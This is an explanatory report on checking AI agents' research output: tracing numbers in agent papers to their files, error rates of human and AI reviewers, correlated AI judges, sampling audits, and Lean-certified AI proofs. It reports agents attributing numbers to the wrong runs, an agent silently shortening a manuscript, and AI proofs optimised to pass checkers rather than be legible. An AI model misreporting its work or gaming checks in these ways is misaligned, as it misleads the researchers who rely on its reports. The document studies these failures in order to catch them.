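A link from a claim to a file helps a reader only if the file supports the claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested how often the files support the numbers in agents' papers. They used the public output of Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each had to write follow-ups to the same fifteen recent papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The 135 submissions included the agents' code, logs and result files as well as the papers.

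An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, first on research integrity, then on completeness, and then on whether the work would satisfy a scientist in the field. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity stage, and none passed all three. GPT-6 Astra had written 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Since the judge was the same model as the most successful agent, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. Like the first judge, it ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. But it passed 12 submissions on integrity, while the first judge had passed six, so the figure of 21 depends heavily on the judge.

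### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge's reasons suggest that so many papers failed the integrity test mainly because they described the work inaccurately, rather than because the agents made up results. Criteria that compared the paper with the code failed 52 percent of the time, and criteria about the source of reported numbers failed 38 percent of the time. Criteria that looked for results typed directly into the code failed only 1 percent of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

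Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files and 53 did not. For 47 of those 53 (89 percent), the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The remaining six had no source in the files, and some of those came from earlier literature or from arithmetic that the agent never saved. Adjusting for how the team drew its sample lowers the 89 percent to 81 percent.

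The mistakes follow a few patterns:

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurs in the files |
| --- | --- |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline it was supposed to improve on |
| An average error over three seeds | The result from one seed |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 for a type of quantum gate | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

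Two members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the checking program's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the true share of unsupported numbers may be somewhat higher.

### Searching for a number and tracing it

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This test passes 87 to 95 percent of unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues made each number wrong by slightly changing its last digits, 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

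Their own program also looks at what the matching value describes. It takes the words around a number in the paper, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value, and compares the words around the number with the entry's label and file path:

score = shared words / √(words in the claim × all distinct words in both)

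Suppose the claim has nine words, the entry has four, and they share three. Together they have ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / √90, or about 0.32. The program then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the false values scores as high.

One submission reported a value of 0.1000 for a model working from raw sensor data. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. But the best-matching entry is a training configuration setting, not a result, and it scores 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program leaves the number uncertified. The human annotator had also judged that the number came from the wrong source. Another paper gave the entropy of half a chain of particles as 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".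 This entry scores 0.38, higher than any of the false values, so the program certifies the number.

Annotators found a proper source for 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified, a precision of 92 percent. On submissions the team had set aside for a final test, they found one for 27 of 29. However, the program certified only about 34 percent of the properly sourced numbers in that test, and 19 of 31 uncertified numbers were fine. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong.

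The submissions that the program could process contained an average of 147 numbers each. If it certifies 23 percent of them, as it did in the final test, somebody still has to check about 113 per paper. A language model can help to sort these. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 percent of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Among the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 had a proper source.

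The high rate of accidental matches also weakens the evidence that agents misattribute numbers more often than they invent them. An invented number would usually match some entry by chance, and an annotator would then label it "wrong source". Of the unsupported numbers, 89 percent had a match, which is about what chance alone would produce. The kind of value each number matched is better evidence. A match with a standard deviation from a related run is less likely to be a coincidence than a match with a timer reading, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few matches came from unrelated lines such as timers. Misattribution is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the 47 numbers, but its exact share is uncertain because they give no count for each pattern. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 1,814 references in 49 papers by ScientistTwo, which found no invented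 references.

The program certified 76 percent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but no more than 17 percent of any other agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the program recognised about half of the properly sourced numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. But if it recognised only half of Sol's properly sourced numbers, it could not have certified 63 percent of all Sol's numbers. Their comparison used a sample with extra certified numbers, which probably hid a real difference in recognition rates. Part of the gap may come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files rather than more accurate reporting.

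Clear labels help a human checker in any case. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend going further by having a script insert each value into the paper from the result file, which they think would prevent most of the misattribution. Inserting values this way would not show that the experiments behind them were sound.

### Which records a reviewer can inspect

Provenance checking of this kind needs the result files, and the benchmark had released all of them. Most developers release less. Besides code and run records, Ding and colleagues looked for a method of checking novelty in their 24 research systems:

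| Record | What a reviewer can do with it | Systems that supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Compare the method with its description | 20 of 24 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | Repeat or follow a particular run | 9 of 24 |
| A method for checking novelty | Judge whether the search for earlier work was adequate | 9 of 24 |

A reviewer who had only the code could rerun an experiment and get a plausible number without learning which run had produced the number in the paper. The figure for novelty is less reliable than the figure for code, because a second person who classified the same systems agreed with the first less often about novelty than about released files.

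Ding and colleagues also looked for external checks in nine systems that use each result to choose the next experiment. Seven only reran experiments mechanically. For an eighth, the developers claimed a validated loop but had no external check. Only one system had an external check during the loop, and it predates today's language-model agents.

### How many errors human reviewers find

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have complete records. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers, each containing nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. The error they noticed most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection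 pointed it out, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

In another trial, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight inserted weaknesses, and 16 percent of them found none. The rate can be much lower for a single flaw, as in an experiment at a machine-learning conference, mentioned in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Training doesn't seem to help much. Short training for two of the three groups in the BMJ trial had only a slight effect, and a Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

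These experiments measured ordinary peer review, in which the reviewer usually sees only the manuscript and is not accountable for it. A researcher about to sign an agent's paper has access to the files and more to lose, so they may find more errors. But if they only read the PDF carefully before signing, they will probably do about as well as peer reviewers, who miss most major errors.

### What AI reviewers find

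AI reviewers have done better than this in some tests and worse in others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through nine configurations of language models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort found the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. The models had found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made the later ones harder, partly by deleting information.

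Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. None of the systems flagged this, although a careful reviewer should ask whether the authors had reported their results selectively when that statement is missing.

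*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested other systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with planted errors. The best systems found 82 to 84 percent of the errors classed as general issues. Two open-weight models built for reviewing found less than 3 percent of all the planted errors, even in machine learning, their own field. Most systems found obvious errors more often than subtle ones. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which also used open-weight models, the best system found 27 percent of single errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. Some of the others appeared in its working log but not in its final review, so a person who read only the review would not have learned of them.

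Litvak's 71 percent can't be compared directly with the roughly 30 percent for human reviewers, because the papers and the errors were different. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, which is about 51 comments and seven errors found per paper. Some of the other comments may be correct, because the original papers had problems of their own, but somebody has to go through them to find out. Litvak did not measure how long that takes.

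### Nine reviewers that count as two

If one AI reviewer misses an error, another may find it. Suppose that each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. If nine reviewers miss errors independently of each other, the chance that all nine miss a given error is

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002 percent.

But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If the nine are worth only two independent reviewers, the chance is

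0.3² = 0.09, or 9 percent.

That is more than 4,000 times as high. The estimate of two that Gusev and Bernal Neira used in their discussion of agent review comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

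Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and applied a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same developer.

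The effective number describes how much information an average of the votes contains. It doesn't give the exact chance that every judge is wrong, so the 9 percent above is only an illustration. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. Independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer for fewer than one item in 1,000. When the nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation among ten open-weight models that judged pairs of answers. Their average vote contained about as much information as that of 3.5 independent judges, which in the illustration would lower the chance that every judge is wrong to about 1.5 percent.

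Litvak's results allow a more direct comparison because they come from reviewing papers rather than judging short texts. If the eleven systems he lists had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them missed a given error would have been about 0.015 percent. In fact, all eleven missed 7 percent of the errors, which is far more than independence would predict but far less than the 29 percent that the best system missed on its own. A second reviewer is therefore worth having, but a unanimous verdict from the eleven systems is weaker evidence than eleven independent verdicts would be.

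Getting the full benefit takes time, however, because someone has to consider what every system found. Together, the eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, though many of the comments were presumably duplicates. Accepting only what most systems agree on would reduce the reading but miss errors that only one system found.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

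In Song's experiment, Claude did little better at reviewing its own work in a fresh session than in the session where it had produced it. It scored 28.6 percent in the fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original one, on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Auditing a random sample

Planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make. Experts can learn how reliable agent review is on real work by checking a random sample of the claims agents have accepted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes that fields publish the resulting error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then accept some kinds of claims on agent review alone, as long as the audits show that agents judge them at least as well as people do.

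Suppose that 5 percent of the accepted claims are wrong. A randomly chosen claim is then right with a probability of 0.95, and the probability that 59 such claims are all right is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If the experts check 59 claims and find no error, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, because a clean sample would have been unlikely otherwise. Lower error rates take larger samples:

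| Error rate to rule out | Claims to check without finding an error |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Lijo's figure of 352 drafts comes from the same calculation with a threshold of 0.85 percent.

A collection with few errors can still fail this audit. If 2 percent of the claims are wrong, there is a 70 percent chance that the sample of 59 includes at least one of them. To allow for one error, experts need a sample of 93, and they have to decide this before they start. If they enlarge the sample only after seeing an error, they raise the chance that a bad collection passes. Statisticians have designed sequential audits that account for this.

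At an hour per claim, auditing 59 claims takes about a week and a half of full-time work, even if the agents have produced thousands of claims. Auditing whole papers is less attractive because, at the three days per item that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed, 59 items would take 177 working days, longer than it would take to review everything their agents produced.

The calculation requires a random sample from the whole collection. The sample isn't random if the experts choose claims that are easy to check or let the agents suggest them. An agent that misreads one dataset may get 40 claims in the same paper wrong, and 59 claims drawn from only three papers could easily miss those errors. The result applies only to the kind of work the experts sampled and to the models that produced and reviewed it.

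The experts also have to recognise errors. If they notice only 30 percent of the errors in the claims they check, roughly the rate in the BMJ trial, finding none in a sample of 59 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 17 percent. To show that it is below 5 percent, they would have to check 199 claims and find no errors. Experts who check a single claim with its files in front of them should do better than peer reviewers, but an expert who only confirmed that a number occurs in the files would pass most of the misattributed numbers.

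Such a sample can't reveal some errors, because if an agent leaves out a failed experiment, the paper contains no claim about it to sample. Litvak's seven undetected errors were omissions like this, so a sampling audit would have missed them too, unless the experts also asked what each paper had left out.

Even a low error rate per claim can lead to a high error rate per paper. If 5 percent of claims are wrong and a paper's conclusion depends on 20 independent claims all being right, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

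### Frozen claims, second teams and automatic gates

A sampling audit gives an error rate for a whole collection, but an author needs to know whether a particular result is sound. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (November 2026) describes a procedure for checking individual results. It focuses on whether the code or formal statement that the tools check matches the author's claim.

The researcher makes the first of four human decisions by stating the claims and the criteria for success. The agent then freezes the list so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with one that is easier to confirm. Several tools test each claim, ideally tools that fail for different reasons, such as a proof checker and a numerical program. The agent writes each tool's code from the frozen wording, because translating code from one tool to the next would spread a single misreading to all of them and make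 their agreement weak evidence. For the second decision, the researcher reviews how the agent interpreted any ambiguous claims.

In the fidelity audit that follows, the auditor, which can be another AI, receives the frozen claims, the source text and the final code, but not the coding agent's reasoning. It translates the code back into plain sentences and compares them with the claims. It also changes one assumption or piece of data at a time and reruns the test. If the test still passes after a change that should have affected the result, it never used that assumption or data. For each mismatch, the researcher decides at the third point whether to retry, accept the result with a label, change the claim openly or give up on it.

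At the end, the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts and settles doubtful entries in a dialog report. The dialog report is a short history of the project that records which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. It quotes the person and counts the corrections each side made to the other. It doesn't calculate the AI's overall share of the work, because a conceptual correction and a thousand lines of code have no common unit.

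The procedure's developers tried the first part on two small claims. One was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of at least zero, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The agent tested both readings with three tools. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both. The three tools took about a minute and a half to check both claims. The author still had to choose between the readings.

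The developers did not run the fidelity audit or write a dialog report for this example, and they did not measure how much human time the procedure takes. They note that in their version the same AI writes the code for every tool and carries out the audit. It could therefore misread a claim the same way each time, much like Kohli's correlated judges.

Having a second team of people repeat the work without AI avoids this problem. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, suggests having an AI do the first analysis and then asking research assistants, the "B Team", to repeat it from scratch. They would do the analysis as they would have before AI, rather than check the AI's code, and would explain their own code line by line to show that they understood it.

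Repeating an analysis by hand takes about as long as doing it by hand originally, so r in the speed-up formula is close to 1 and delegation saves almost no time on that project. Fletcher expects the saving to come from projects that nobody repeats because the AI has already shown that they lead nowhere. Suppose one idea in four works out and an assistant needs two months to test each. Each success then takes an average of eight months of the assistant's time without the AI, but only two if the AI screens the ideas perfectly first.

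Fletcher would let the researcher tell the assistants roughly what answer to expect, and would initially assume that any difference is the assistants' mistake. This makes agreement less convincing, because assistants will search for errors until they get the expected answer and have no reason to look once they do. Withholding the AI's answer until they have finished would fix this with little extra work. A reader commenting on the proposal doubted that anyone could keep assistants from using AI. If they did use it, the second analysis could repeat the errors of the first. Fletcher has not reported any results, and he acknowledges that the arrangement is bad for assistants, who would no longer train as co-authors.

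Automatic checks need much less human time for each result. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality*, used Claude and GPT agents to design experiments, write analysis code and draft text for a study of game-playing programs. Before each experiment, the team wrote a plan with numerical success criteria and stored a digital fingerprint of it so that any later change would show. They tested each analysis script on cases where the script should find an effect and cases where it should not. A script produced every number in the paper from the logged games, and an automatic check compared the numbers with the logs.

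Shin and colleagues also reviewed every design and result. Between them, these checks caught two errors: a statistic that included decisions the program had made after running out of ammunition, and a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so. The team doesn't say which check caught which error. The written criteria also limited how the team could present its results. It had defined in advance what would count as strong success for a new training method, and it kept the verdict of partial success even after a later analysis looked more favourable.

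| | Frozen claims and fidelity audit | Second team | Preregistered gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed in advance | The wording of the claims | The question | The plan and the criteria for success |
| Who or what does the checking | Several tools, an auditor and the researcher | People working without AI | Scripts, with review by the authors |
| Errors it suits best | A test that doesn't match the claim | A poor choice in the first analysis | Numbers that don't match the logs, and goals that change after the results |
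| Evidence so far | The first part, on two claims | None for Fletcher's version | One project, with two errors caught |

The outdated definition in Hall's study of voting by mail is a test case for all three procedures. The result would have passed preregistered gates, because the plan would have contained the same definition and every number would have matched the files. Freezing the claims would have helped only if someone had noticed that "universal voting by mail" was ambiguous after 2020. Straus found the problem by doing the work of a second team.

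## Mathematics, where a proof can be certain and still not understood

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, whereas no audit of an agent's experiments covers every step. Checking correctness then takes people very little time, which removes a large part of r in the speed-up formula. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they had in mind and work out why it is true.

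### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs are correct (Computational Complexity, 2026). A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof. People and AI models usually write these proofs with tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps. A tactic has to produce a fully detailed argument. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, so a bug in a tactic doesn't endanger the result.

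A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several programming languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in more than one. A proof can also contain a deliberate gap. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof so that people can work on whatever depends on it. A reader can find such gaps with one command that lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any "sorry". But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

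### A true theorem about no numbers

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that someone translating it into Lean makes a slip and describes an even number as one that leaves a remainder of 2, instead of 0, when divided by 2:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h1 : n > 2) (h2 : n % 2 = 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
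  omega
```

The first two lines state that for every whole number n that meets conditions h1 and h2, there are primes p and q that add up to n. But division by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so no number meets h2. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the statement is true for every n. The last two lines use a tactic for whole-number arithmetic to find the contradiction in the conditions. Lean accepts the proof, although it has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

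A reader can catch this by trying an example. The number 4 ought to meet both conditions, but it leaves a remainder of 0 and fails h2. The reader can also replace the conclusion with something absurd, such as 0 = 1. The proof still works, which could not happen if any number met the conditions. In practice, a statement may depend on dozens of definitions from a library, and the mistake can be in any of them.

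The conditions in a formal statement can also be too loose. Fermat's last theorem says that for n greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that this assumes the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. They add that somebody could tamper with a definition in Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs depend on.

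The few measured rates of such mismatches vary widely. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems in December 2025, 50 addressed the wrong question. These 50 answers were in ordinary prose, but Lean would have accepted a faithful translation of any of them. Reviewers found no translation errors in the 44 formal conjectures about integer sequences, but by the same calculation as for a sampling audit, the error rate could still be as high as about 6.6 percent. Software can score how well a formal statement matches its source, which may shorten the review, but *From Solvers to Research* warns that a high score doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing. When Google DeepMind tested its systems on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts first translated the problems into formal language.

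The effort of checking a statement depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof, so checking may take an afternoon even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

### From a proof to a textbook

In his August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides problem-solving into five stages. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds a stage whenever the goal would reward something useless. Counting every solution would reward wrong ones, and counting only verified solutions would still reward proofs that nobody can explain. The database of Erdős problems already has dozens of proofs by AI, and several of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to vouch for the proofs.

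| Stage | What it requires | What AI had changed by August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | A proof | Much faster in many cases |
| Verification | A check that the proof is correct | Much faster in many cases, through automatic translation into Lean |
| Exposition | An account that other mathematicians can follow | Clean prose that often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones |
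| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work | Little, though AI could help journals to sort submissions |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks in its natural generality and with its best proof | Little; Tao thinks this stage suits AI least |

Generating a proof with AI now takes little time or money. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test, four AI systems available in May 2026 tried ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a proof that expert referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

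Tao expects AI-written exposition to improve, but he thinks it can also become too smooth. A text that makes routine and difficult steps look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. A human author who struggles with a step usually leaves traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to tell where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covering it in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

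He argues that authors and their tools cannot automate acceptance, because other mathematicians have to work through the result and build it into their own research. Good writing can encourage them, and an AI filter could save referees time by rejecting papers with missing references or incoherent arguments, but mathematicians still have to do that work themselves. If agents speed up only generation and verification, proofs pile up waiting for the later stages.

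Part of this claim is true by definition, because Tao counts only what people do as acceptance. Agreement that a theorem is correct, which is a narrower kind of acceptance, is already becoming automatic. In August 2026 an internal Claude model found that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, which settled a question that had been open for about 80 years. The paper is about 120 pages long, and Yang-Hui He believes mathematicians now accept it because Claude also translated the whole proof into Lean. He expects them to referee long proofs this way from now on. Lean can save a referee from searching for errors, but a mathematician who wants to use a proof's method elsewhere still has to learn it.

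### What people did after the proofs

How much work remains after an AI finds a proof depends partly on how familiar the proof's methods are. In May 2026 GPT-5.4 found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Yang-Hui He, it used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in combinatorics did not usually use. Although the methods were new to this problem, mathematicians already knew them, so there were experts who could take the argument further. Noga Alon and colleagues published remarks on the disproof, and Will Sawin has since found a better proof.

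Another result from the summer of 2026 concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line, the critical line. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which names Claude as its author, proves that at least two thirds of them lie on this line and are simple, meaning not repeated. The previous record was five twelfths. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. The paper attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, so Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, who joined after the proof, worked mainly on exposition. They studied the result, set it in context and took responsibility for communicating it.

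Sometimes people understand a proof long before a computer has checked it. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began putting the proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean, a project expected to take years. By early September 2026 Claude had completed a formalization in eleven days, using about fourteen million lines of code. Buzzard's team still has work to do, because Claude took a somewhat different route through the literature. Earlier that year Klowden and Tao had estimated that translating a proof into formal language took five to ten times as long as writing it.

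The Navier–Stokes proof left readers with much more to do. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had shown a solution can develop a singularity in finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, which has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote his essay, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it.

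Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the same problem with help from AI. Computational Complexity reports that in September they made three results public, all verified in Lean, and held back a fourth because its check had not finished. Gamburd relates that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in half an hour on the telephone. That is far too short to verify such a proof, but Buckmaster could explain the ideas that quickly because he had followed the work for a year and Tao could ask him questions. OpenAI's proof had no author who could do this, and the economist Filipe Campante remarks on how much Tao and his students wished for one. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

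Gamburd sees OpenAI's proof as a break with the past. When Appel and Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases for the four-colour theorem in 1976, people had devised the strategy and could explain it. He argues that for three centuries, apart from a handful of contested exceptions, mathematicians understood whatever they certified. Klowden and Tao, however, note that papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees don't always check them line by line unless the result is important. Referees rely partly on the "smell" of an argument, such as whether it has a clear strategy for the main difficulty. An AI trained only to be formally correct may write proofs that look professional but have no smell, so referees can't use this shortcut even as the number of proofs rises.

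Mathematicians can presumably still read the 166 pages, but Gamburd also predicts proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because training rewards AI for proofs that pass the checker, whether or not they are legible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, at first looked like one of these.

### Seventeen million lines, certified in a day

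On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a broader family of functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he explained that he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to the problem and thought he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. The 250,000-page written version that many newspapers mentioned was a joke, for which he apologised.

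The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that vanishes many times over at every point to be counted. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, which limits the number of points. Calculus shows how often the function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no derivatives. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes a substitute for derivatives, a chain of transformations called theta lifts that each imitate one repetition of a zero. Alpöge found the right setting, and Claude proposed that counting primes up to X would take a chain of length √X.

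The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The groups checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

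They certified the proof in a day, partly because they didn't have to write or debate the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib twenty months earlier, when they had no proof to fit it to. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Few new theorems already have a trusted formal statement, so this case is a poor guide to how long certification takes in general.

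Reading the proof was harder. It consisted of 175,188 files, only one of which contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report. Volunteers found that the final argument made up 6.6 percent of the code, or more than a million lines. The rest developed the mathematics that the argument relied on, much of it established but not yet in Mathlib. When the volunteers deleted everything the final theorem didn't use, they removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the remaining code never compiled.

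Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff published two much shorter versions of the proof. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the other has about 300,000 lines, with notes to guide a reader. Sernau unfolded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that spanned the old files, and then put definitions back in. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice. The editing was safe because Lean would reject any cut that broke the proof.

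So the length of the first certificate was a bad guide to the argument's complexity, which weakens Gamburd's prediction. It also suggests that AI can do part of what Tao calls canonicalization, replacing a first proof with a better one. But line count is an easy target to measure, and the shortest version wasn't the one Sernau's team wrote for readers. When it appeared, no mathematician had read it through.

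Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version by computer and found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he is also writing an account of the mathematics with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but several intermediate results still lacked proofs that a reader could easily follow. Rubinstein breaks the main argument into 15 steps. They link the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions and depend on objects that must be divisible by very high powers although their size is limited. These objects look like the whole-number counterparts of Stepanov's function with too many zeros.

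Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are attempts to restate the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by the end of November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report. The groups that certified the proof needed a day, but nobody has measured how long it takes to understand it. If a specialist got through ten pages a day, a rate invented for illustration, the shorter account would take 23 working weeks.

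On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a proof that builds on this one and extends it to further zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three outside results as declared assumptions. Here too, someone still has to compare those assumptions with the published theorems they are supposed to represent, because Lean can't do that.

Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand the proof. In a footnote to his announcement, he wrote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he pointed to the Lean code to settle any doubt. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that no human fully understood the proof.

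The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The rules predate AI proofs, but the waiting period allows time for the digestion that Tao describes.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

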